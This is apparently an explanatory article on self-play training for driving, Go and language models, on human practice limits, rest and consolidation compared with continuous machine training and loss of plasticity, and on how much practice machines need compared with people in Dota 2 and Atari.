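A car with cameras has to drive from images, so a simulator that trains it must render them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) presents Gigapixel, a simulator that limits the computation needed for rendering by drawing each road user as a plain box and each lane as a strip. It runs at 50,000 steps a second on one GPU.

That was still too slow for learning from images by trial and error alone, so training had two stages. First, a small teacher policy learned by self-play for 25 billion steps, using lists of positions as input, as in Gigaflow. A larger student policy then drove every car in the simulator from images, while the teacher computed the action it would have taken in each situation. The student learned to imitate those actions in 150 million steps. In a test with a simpler network, this method reached a given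 score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

Training the student on roads filled with copies of itself also helped. On HUGSIM, a benchmark with realistic images, one version of the student scored 33.2, compared with 30.1 when it controlled only one car during training and 18.6 when it only imitated recorded trajectories. Before these tests, Rowe and colleagues had adapted the network to real camera images using pairs of real and simulated views. Their best policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. In the hardest scenes, it scored 21.6 and the human-trained version scored 32.5, often because it gave way to aggressive cars and then got stuck.

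*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition, aims for more varied traffic than Gigaflow, whose pedestrians move by the same steering model as its cars (*SHRED*, 2026). It uses real street maps and gives cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving. It also adds building sites, crashed vehicles and road users that follow fixed rules, such as jaywalkers, parked cars and drivers who keep a set distance. These additions are partly meant to stop the policy from relying on every other road user being a copy of itself.

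TerraZero runs at 1.3 million steps a second on one GPU and 2.8 million on eight. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000 on eight, but that is its speed without filtering. With filtering, Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million, so TerraZero is a little over twice as fast, though the hardware may differ. TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan's val14 test, barely above Gigaflow's 93.8. The gain was larger on InterPlan, a set of rare situations such as accidents and roadworks, where TerraZero scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system. This comparison favours TerraZero, because many of these situations resemble ones its simulator generates to give it practice with rare hazards.

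### Going round in circles

A policy can beat its previous version without getting better overall. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors mostly plays rock. Its successor learns to play paper and wins easily. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock, so it is no better than the first even though each version beat the one before it.

Training against a pool of past opponents makes this less likely, because the policy has to do well against all of them. If rock, paper and scissors are equally common in the pool, no single choice wins more often than it loses. In a method called fictitious play, each player finds the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In rock-paper-scissors,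 that means playing each option a third of the time. The latest policy may keep cycling even as the averages converge. Convergence is also guaranteed only if the players find perfect replies, which neural networks rarely do.

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes a team that built a pool of opponents by storing a copy of its policy every 1,000 episodes, up to 25 copies, and picked one at random for each episode. Because copies from one training run may still resemble one another, the team also trained three policies with different styles of play and put their stored versions into the pool for a fourth. OpenAI Five also trained against its earlier versions. For AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained extra policies solely to find weaknesses in the main ones.

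### Private conventions

In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. That guarantee doesn't extend to driving, where people have to coordinate and there may be several equally good ways to do it. Copies of a policy can drive together safely whether they all keep left or all keep right. Both conventions earn the same reward for arriving safely, but a policy that has learned to keep left will crash among drivers who keep right.

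Sisask and colleagues found a subtler example. They set up 63 scenes in which two copies would collide at a junction unless one gave way. None collided. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road stopped for the one on the side road, the opposite of the traffic rules. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had worked out who goes first without using the lines at all, which is little help to a human driver who relies on them. (The training reward did not include a penalty for failing to give way.)

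Gigaflow's policy never learned from human driving, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had to build some conventions into its reward, which favours the correct direction of travel and the middle of the lane. They call the reward minimal. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, see it as nine terms that somebody had to tune by hand. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings of human driving, Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recordings themselves and 0.50 for cars that never move.

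Cornelisse and colleagues replaced most of this tuning with a small amount of human data. They first trained a policy to imitate recorded drivers and froze it. A second policy then learned by self-play, with a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, plus a penalty for choosing actions with very different probabilities from the frozen one. It practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years, in 15 hours on a consumer graphics card. They then tested it among replayed human drivers:

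| Training | Collisions where the policy was at fault | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Mainly imitation, 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. But the policies left the road more often than with self-play alone. The replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does, so the test can't show how people would respond to the policy. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar anchor but takes it from a large model of human traffic.

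### A hole shared by every copy

Self-play can leave weaknesses even in Go, which seems a safe case for it because the game has two players, one winner and no need to coordinate. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned from millions of games against itself and plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to beat it.

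Researchers froze KataGo, a leading Go program, and trained a second program only to defeat it, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It was not good at Go in general. Its best-known method is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe until it is too late. The same attack worked on other leading Go programs without further training. People could learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

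Self-play had not exposed the weakness because copies of KataGo seldom created such positions for one another. A copy that misjudges rings also misjudges the value of attacking them, and adding past versions as opponents doesn't help if they all misjudge rings too. More games would mostly have repeated positions that KataGo already handled well. Every copy of the network has the same weights and so had the same weakness, whereas human experts tend to have different ones.

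In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) studied three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original network's design caused the weakness. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs in most games, usually with a new variation on the ring. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular examples without learning to handle rings in general. Finding another weakness also took much less work than removing the whole class of weaknesses.

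### Language models that set their own problems

A language model answering a mathematics question has no natural opponent, so researchers have supplied one in several ways. In SPIN (2024), a model learns to tell its previous version's answers from human ones. In SPIRAL (2025), copies of a model play simple games, such as a small form of poker, against each other in text. Since 2025, the most common arrangement has been a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Sometimes a single model alternates between the roles, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes, and sometimes each role has its own copy.

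The challenger can't simply earn a reward whenever the solver fails, because it would then write impossible or meaningless problems. *R-Zero* (2025) rewards problems of medium difficulty. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree on the most common answer, the main part of the challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This is highest when half the attempts agree and zero when they all do. It recreates the uncertain outcome that two equal players produce without any formula. Separate networks may work better than one for this purpose, as *SPADE* (2026) reports for Tool-R0, a system that learns to use software tools.

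Training also requires a way to check whether an answer is right, which the rules provide in chess. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses small programming tasks, so a computer can check each answer by running the code. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2026) uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification. *R-Zero* instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct and trains on it. The accuracy of these training answers fell from about 79% to 63% over three rounds, as the problems got harder.

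Beating a copy of itself proves little about a model's ability, so researchers measure progress on fixed sets of problems written by people. *Absolute Zero* raised a seven-billion-weight coding model's average score by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 5 in programming. *R-Zero* raised a four-billion-weight model's average score by about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. Both papers describe their method as using no data, which refers only to the practice problems. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, unlike AlphaZero, which started from random weights.

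These gains don't continue indefinitely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study in which training collapsed unless the new problems were filtered and the reward was tied to something outside the model. The same survey notes that long conversations between copies drift towards the same few themes whatever the starting topic, which makes it harder to keep producing new problems. Most of the successes are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, but a judge made from the same model may make the same mistakes as the solver. In November 2026, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* still listed tasks without a reliable check among the main directions for future research.

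## Continuous training compared with human fatigue and sleep

A program that plays against copies of itself can practise for as long as its hardware keeps running, while people need rest and can practise well for only a few hours a day. But people continue to learn while they rest, and a network that trains for too long can lose its ability to learn.

### How long people can practise

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. Their performance had clearly declined after half an hour, according to a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), *The vigilance decrement*. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how they were doing could restore it, but urging them to concentrate had no effect. Later studies, summarised in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and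 Cross-Task Detection*, typically find that the decline occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

Psychologists still disagree about why people's attention declines during long tasks. *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* lists three theories: the task uses up mental resources faster than they recover (overload), it is too dull to hold attention (underload), or people gradually put less effort into it (motivational control). In an experiment in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a habitual response whenever a certain signal appeared. Over four blocks, their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% when the task was demanding but stayed at about 65% when it was easy, which fits overload better than underload.

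Other evidence points to motivation. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from background events, or may want to be surer before reporting one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that this greater caution accounts for much of the decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the question as open seventy-five years after Mackworth.

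Practising a skill is more varied than watching a pointer, but it also has a daily limit. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, asked 30 violin students to keep a diary for a week. They wanted to measure deliberate practice, meaning effortful work on particular weaknesses with close attention to the result. The two groups of better players were alike in most respects, and both differed from students who were training as music teachers:

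| | Two better groups | Future music teachers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice alone, per day | 3.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Practice sessions per week | 19.5 | 7.1 |
| Sleep per day | 8.6 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Naps per week | 2.8 hours | 0.9 hours |

A session lasted about 80 minutes in every group, so the better players practised more often rather than for longer at a stretch.

The diaries record what the students chose to do, so they don't prove that a fifth hour would have been wasted. Ericsson and colleagues review better evidence from training studies in which people practised for one to eight hours a day. Practice beyond two hours brought less benefit, and beyond four essentially none. For typing, the useful limit may be nearer one hour.

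The limit doesn't seem to be simply that the brain can't keep working. In early experiments, people multiplied numbers in their heads for 12 hours a day with little decline in performance. But they came to dislike it so much that Ericsson and colleagues doubt anyone could have continued beyond four days.

A policy has no such aversion, and it computes its ten-millionth action with the same arithmetic as its first. A program that never stops gets six times as much practice as a person who practises four hours a day, or 24 times as much if the person can usefully practise for only one hour. In the ANYmal run, using 4,096 robots multiplied practice by 4,096, nearly 700 times the factor of six. Real projects may gain less than a factor of six from tirelessness. OpenAI Five trained for about 60% of its ten months, an average of 14.4 hours a day, which is 3.6 times the person's four hours.

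### Learning during rest

The factor of six leaves out the other 20 hours of a person's day, but some learning appears to continue during them. In 2002, Matthew Walker and colleagues reported that people became faster at a finger-tapping sequence overnight, without further practice. *Lifespan developmental invariance in memory consolidation* reports a similar result for a different task, in which people of nearly all ages responded faster after a 24-hour gap than at the end of the first session.

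A 24-hour gap includes both a day awake and a night's sleep, so that result can't show which helped. *The Consolidation of Implicit Sequence Memory in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* compared healthy people with patients whose breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The healthy group was faster at the start of the second session than at the end of the first, but the patients were not. This suggests sleep matters, although the patients may have differed in other ways. The gain was in general speed, and neither group's knowledge of the particular sequence changed significantly.

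People may also be faster after a break because they are no longer tired. *Recurrent boosting effects of short inactivity delays on performance* describes a boost that appears after 5 to 30 minutes of rest and is gone four or five hours later, but its size predicted how much people had improved two days later.

Spreading practice over time is another way to benefit from rest. Research on spacing shows that breaks between sessions can improve learning in subjects from vocabulary to mathematics. Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues note in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition* (2025) that motor skills have received much less attention.

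In 2019, Bönstrup and colleagues had people tap a five-key sequence for ten seconds, rest for ten seconds and repeat. People often tapped faster just after a break than just before it, and these gains added up to nearly all of their early improvement. The researchers concluded that the learning took place during the breaks. According to *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning*, these gains are up to four times as large as those reported after a night's sleep.

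Finger fatigue before the break does not seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds*, 181 people practised for only five seconds at a time, which should have tired them less, but they performed much like the people who had practised for ten.

Das and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving one group breaks and having another practise for the same total time without them. If people learned during the breaks, the first group should have ended up more skilled. It performed better during training, but the advantage disappeared in a test that both groups began after a three-second countdown. The groups were still equal after five minutes' rest. This held for 85 people in the laboratory and 358 online.

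In another experiment, some people tapped a new sequence every time, so they had no sequence to learn. Their gains across the breaks were as large as those of people who repeated one sequence. The gains shrank when they could no longer see the next sequence during the break, so part of the effect came from planning the first few taps. The two groups' speed changed differently during practice, which is when the learning seems to have happened.

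These experiments are stronger evidence than the five-second test, because they include people who had no breaks and people who had nothing to learn. However, *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning* still attributes most early learning to the breaks. It measures the gain by comparing the last second before a break with the first second after it, so recovery and planning could also contribute to its result.

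### Replay in brains and in buffers

One explanation for learning during rest is that the brain replays recent experience. In the usual account, the hippocampus quickly stores the day's events and reactivates these memories during sleep, and the slower-learning cortex gradually absorbs them. *To Replay, Perchance to Consolidate* (Genzel and Robertson, 2015) discusses an experiment by Ramanathan and colleagues in which patterns of brain activity from practising a new motor skill recurred mainly after the practice. The replay was related to later changes in performance.

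A replay buffer divides the work similarly. It stores each step immediately, while the network learns from the stored steps slowly. Sampling these steps at random gives the network more variety than consecutive steps would, and lets it return many times to a rare event, such as the one time a robot caught itself mid-fall.

A buffer returns exact records, whereas the sleeping brain seems to extract general patterns and connect them with older knowledge, as Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Sleep also leaves an animal unable to respond to danger, which Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, take as a sign that its benefits must be large. A program doesn't have to stop acting to learn from stored experience. In Parallel Q-Learning, one process keeps acting in the simulated worlds while two others learn from the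 buffer.

### Forgetting, and learning too much from the start

Replay also protects a network from forgetting. The gradient depends only on the current data, so training on a new task can change weights that an earlier task needs. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. It solves the first task when a = 1 and the second when a + b = 0. Gradient descent on the first task gives a = 1 and b = 0. Training on the second task alone then moves both weights by the same amount, to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and the network no longer solves the first task. If data from the first task is replayed during this training, the weights move towards a = 1 and b = −1, which solves both tasks.

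Training on the first task moves a to 1. On the second task the sum is now 1 too high, and since both weights affect it equally, training lowers each by 0.5. This gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which solves the second task but undoes half of the progress on the first. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 would solve both, and training on a mixture of the tasks would find those values.

In large networks this is known as catastrophic forgetting. Besides replaying old data, engineers can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks (elastic weight consolidation), or freeze the old weights and add new ones. In a simulator the simplest remedy is often to keep some worlds running on each task, so that every task stays in the data. Staggered starts similarly keep all stages of an episode in the data, and a pool of past opponents keeps different styles of play in it.

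A buffer can cause the opposite problem by giving early experience too much weight. Suppose a learner stores one new step at a time and, after each, trains on 256 steps drawn at random from everything stored so far. When the buffer holds t steps, it draws each one 256/t times on average. Adding this up from the moment a step enters the buffer at position s until the buffer holds T steps gives

number of draws ≈ 256 × ln(T/s)

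By the time the buffer holds a million steps, the learner has used the 100th step about 2,360 times and the 500,000th only about 180 times. The 100th step comes from a policy that could barely act, and the network may fit this early data so closely that it learns less from later data.

Waiting until the buffer is full before training avoids most of the imbalance, and thousands of worlds fill it quickly. Another remedy is to keep the buffer but reset part of the network to random weights, so that this part learns from good and bad experience together. In a related problem, a network that trains on part of a dataset first and then on the rest may perform worse on new examples. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) classes this as a form of lost plasticity.

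### Loss of plasticity

A network that forgets a task can usually learn it again, but one that loses plasticity becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell apart one pair of categories, such as cats and houses, then a different pair, and so on for thousands of equally difficult tasks. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it learned about as well as or worse than a linear network, which can't represent anything complicated.

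They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, using PPO. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The physics stayed the same throughout, but a policy's training data change whenever its behaviour does, so the network receives changing data even on a fixed task.

Two changes inside the networks help explain the decline. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's weights drift so far that its input is always negative, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. Most units in the ant's network became dormant during training. The weights also kept growing. In a network that rescales its signals, an update of a given size has about a tenth of the effect on weights ten times as large, so learning slows.

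Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, measures how much each unit is used and keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used ones to new random weights. It preserved the network's ability to learn throughout their tests on the photographs. On the ant, it worked best with a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty alone also helped, but it kept the weights so small that the policy couldn't settle on good behaviour. Several popular training techniques made the loss of learning ability worse. One was the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates, although specially tuned settings for Adam helped the ant considerably.

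A collapse like the ant's is not inevitable in long runs, as the trillion-step run of Beukman and colleagues shows.

Later work has identified conditions that make the loss milder. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less of it when tasks changed gradually, and suggests blending one task into the next to avoid abrupt changes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate again restores much of what a network loses as its weights grow. *FIRE* (2026) reviews other methods that partly return the weights to an earlier or random state.

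Language models lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they made a copy, trained it on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw it away. At first the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, since the other languages helped. Eventually every model got worse. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

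T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with seven billion, after about 9 trillion. The largest model they tested had less than a third of a billion weights, so these predictions are uncertain. They do agree with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models with a billion weights became harder to adapt after more than two trillion tokens, while models with seven billion showed no consistent sign of this at two trillion.

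The decline was fairly small, and it also appeared when the languages were mixed from the start. Measured by when learning returned to its initial speed, it came after 475 billion tokens with mixed data for the 27-million-weight model, compared with 320 billion without mixing. The cause remains unclear. One layer of the 53-million-weight model ended up with more than 95% of its units dormant, but in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity of the three the researchers examined closely, the share of dormant units stopped growing early.

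### When the hardware fails

Hardware failures also interrupt training, and they become more frequent as a run uses more GPUs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an illustrative rate of one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, or about six years. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have a failure every 3.1 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports nearly the same rate for Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours.

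In synchronous training, one failed GPU stops them all. The system has to find the fault, replace the machine, reconnect everything and reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. If failures come every F minutes and each costs R minutes, then

fraction of time spent training = 1 − R/F

Adding GPUs reduces F and can also increase R. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. At the larger scale, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to recover. That leaves 44% of the time for training, or 10.7 hours a day, which is less time than a person spends awake.

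Their solution divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with less data per update. When the group returns, it fetches the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for one update while it catches up. This cuts the time lost per failure to about three minutes.

| Training run | GPUs | Time spent training |
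| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, everything stops | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, only one group stops | about 100,000 | 80% |

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the ByteDance figure, reports that 17% of the incidents recorded on the company's training platform over three months were restarts people made deliberately to change the code or data. Some failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study in which the figure was 73%.

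Faults that don't stop the run are the hardest to find. Salpekar and colleagues describe a machine that silently corrupted 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion. They traced 37 broadly similar interruptions to seven machines, and some investigations took days.

All these runs trained language models on text. Reinforcement learning with asynchronous actors should be less fragile in one respect. If an actor fails, the run loses only the data from that actor's worlds, though a failure in the learner still stops the updates.

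### Frozen weights and proposals for sleep

Most networks stop learning when their developers release them. A language model's weights stay fixed from then on, and whatever it picks up during a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

Developers freeze the weights partly because of the problems described above. Dohare and colleagues write that continuing to train a network on new data usually doesn't work well, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. Developers commonly train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together instead, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model.

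Behrouz and colleagues propose that models should instead alternate between waking phases, when they take in new information, and sleep phases, when they receive little or no input. Some parts of their model change often and others rarely. Before an update overwrites what a fast-changing part holds, the program adds a few new weights to a slower part. It trains these weights until the updated model gives much the same answers as the old one, and leaves the slower part's older weights unchanged, which protects earlier knowledge.

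In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice texts about the new material, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to produce unusual combinations. The program trains a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the model for texts that improve the copy's performance.

One test asked models questions about a passage they had studied but could no longer see:

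| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passage alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier self-training method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, in which the model writes its own training texts. SEAL does this too, so the sleep method outperforms existing work by only two to three percentage points. Consolidation mattered more in a test with two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang. A standard model that learned one after the other lost most of its gains, while a model with three consolidation stages translated nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

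Lee and colleagues use sleep for a shorter-term purpose. A language model can look back over only a limited stretch of text, and some designs add "fast weights", a small memory of fixed size that the model rewrites as it reads. When their model reaches that limit, it stops taking in new text, goes over the existing text several more times to improve the fast weights, and then clears the text. Its ordinary weights don't change.

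To test this, the researchers showed a model four strings of 24 zeros and ones, removing each before the next appeared. The model then had to give the first digit each string would have after a fixed rule had transformed it t times. A higher t requires more calculation but no more memory. A standard model with fast weights got much worse as t rose, so the difficulty was not only storage. Extra passes during sleep improved performance, most of all on problems that required many steps of reasoning. The model could then answer in a single pass because it had already done the work during sleep.

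Sleep would also interrupt a model's work less than a person's. With a method like that of Behrouz and colleagues, one copy could consolidate what it had learned while others kept answering users, and then pass its new weights to them.

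## How much practice machines need compared with people

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience. In practice, researchers compare how much experience different learners need to reach the same level of skill. The experience rate then determines how long that takes:

time to reach the level = experience needed / experience rate

A program that needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person, but practices 40,000 times as fast, reaches the same skill in a quarter of the time. It learns faster than the person when measured in days, but far more slowly when measured in hours of practice.

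### Dota 2: 45,000 years against 12,000 hours

OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, or about 394 million hours, by the time it beat the world champions. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that a human professional needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice.

| How the program's play is counted | Hours | Ratio to 20,000 hours | Ratio to 12,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
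| Per game | 394 million | 19,700 | 32,900 |
| Per hero, five to a team | 1.97 billion | 98,600 | 164,000 |

The count per hero is arguably fairer, since a person controls one hero at a time. But the five heroes on a team play in the same match, so their records overlap considerably.

BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* quotes Brockman as saying that the system played "100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". The program was playing 180 years a day at the time, so each "lifetime" was about 15,800 hours, which is a professional's practice time rather than a whole life.

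A person who played eight hours a day would need four to seven years to reach the range of hours Brockman gave. OpenAI Five took ten months, so running many copies at once more than made up for the extra practice it needed.

This comparison favors the program, which would presumably have needed much more practice to play the full game from the screen. It played with 17 heroes, while a professional has to know more than a hundred. OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25, and it reached roughly the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes, but it was improving too slowly to be ready for the final. The program also received positions, health and items as numbers and saw the whole visible map at once, whereas a person has to scroll. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2 heroes?*, OpenAI's researchers thought that learning from the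 screen image would have taken thousands more GPUs.

Other factors also widen the gap in practice time. The program started from random weights, while Brockman's hours leave out everything a person knows before the first match, as well as time spent watching other players or reading guides. Training also continued through changes to the game's rules and the network's size, so some of the practice probably went into readjusting. The program's final skill, which was above an ordinary professional's, can't explain much of the gap. In August 2018 it still lost to professional teams after about 10,000 years of play, 4,400 to 7,300 times as much practice as one of their players had.

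After the corrections that can be quantified, the ratio is therefore still at least in the thousands. Nobody can measure how much prior knowledge helps people learn Dota, but researchers have measured its effect in simpler games.

### Atari: from 38 days to two hours

Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s became the standard test of sample efficiency. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind compared a method called DQN with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN learned each game separately from the screen image and the score. It had about 38 days of play per game, more than 450 times as much practice as the tester, and reached at least 75% of the tester's score on more than half of 49 games.

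Researchers later gave the program only as much practice as the tester had. The resulting benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. Scores are on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the tester's score.

EfficientZero, from Ye and colleagues' *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first method to pass the tester on average, with a mean score of about 190% and a median a little above 100%. It learns a world model and searches in it before each move, much as AlphaZero searches using the actual rules of chess. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer and colleagues reached about the tester's level without search. Their method, BBF, uses a larger network and a replay buffer, makes eight updates for every step of play, and regularly resets parts of the network so that it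 doesn't overfit its earliest data.

Both methods need less experience because they do more computation on each step of it. Over about eight years, this cut the practice needed to reach roughly human scores by a factor of several hundred. Since the networks began with random weights and the tester had decades of experience seeing and handling objects, the networks arguably learned more from their two hours than the tester did.

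There are reasons not to go that far. The benchmark's designers picked its 26 games because existing methods could already make progress on them. It leaves out *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything. The programs also remained far below the tester on some games, which the averages don't show. The tester was competent but not an expert, so a score of 100% is well short of the best human scores.

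ARC Prize, the foundation behind a newer set of games, objects more broadly to Atari as a test because researchers developed and tested their methods on the same games. With no hidden test set, some of the programs' skill may have come from the developers. ARC Prize also objects that researchers mostly ignored efficiency.

### Why people need so little practice

Dubey and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a small game in the style of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door, and gave players no instructions. People finished it in just under two minutes on average. A reinforcement-learning program needed about four million actions, or roughly 37 hours, to do the same.

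Dubey and colleagues then changed the pictures but kept the rules. When plain coloured blocks replaced the key, spikes and enemies, people took more than four minutes. When harmful things were drawn as attractive ones, people took about six. In other versions, players could no longer tell objects from background, or see that two ladders were the same kind of thing. With nearly all these clues gone, people took around 20 minutes, died far more often and wandered about much of the level.

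Prior knowledge therefore made about a tenfold difference in this game. Knowing what a key is for mattered less than knowing that the scene consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike. The program did about equally well whether a key looked like a key or like a block, because it had no prior knowledge of either. It did worse when similar things no longer looked similar, presumably because its network is designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

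Even the stripped-down game took people only about a hundredth of the program's time. Some of the remaining gap may come from knowledge that the experiment couldn't remove, such as the idea that a game has a goal. The rest probably comes from how people learn.

People may need less practice because they build a model of objects and their effects and plan with it. Tsividis and colleagues tested this idea in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Their program represents a game as a list of object types with rules for what happens when two objects touch. It learned 90 simple games about as efficiently as people did. However, it was given the objects rather than having to find them in an image, and its designers had chosen a kind of rule that suits such games. The result shows that a learner with the right assumptions can learn this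 efficiently, but it doesn't explain where those assumptions come from.

Tsividis and colleagues' program also explores deliberately, by seeking contact with objects whose effects it hasn't learned yet. Many reinforcement-learning methods explore by adding randomness to their actions, which works badly when the first reward is far away. A person who sees a key in a game can head for it, but if reaching it takes 20 correct choices in a row from four possible actions, random play succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

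Another explanation is that evolution did much of the training in advance. Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that most animal behaviour depends on brain wiring present at birth, which natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A foal can stand within hours of birth, which is hard to explain by trial and error. On this view, a human lifetime should be compared with only the last part of a machine's training, after it has acquired general abilities.

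Evolution can't have passed on very detailed knowledge, however. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so there is about one bit for every 17,000 connections. What we inherit must be mostly rules for wiring a brain and dispositions to learn certain things, such as that objects persist when they go out of sight, and none of it is specific to Dota.

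### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games with few actions

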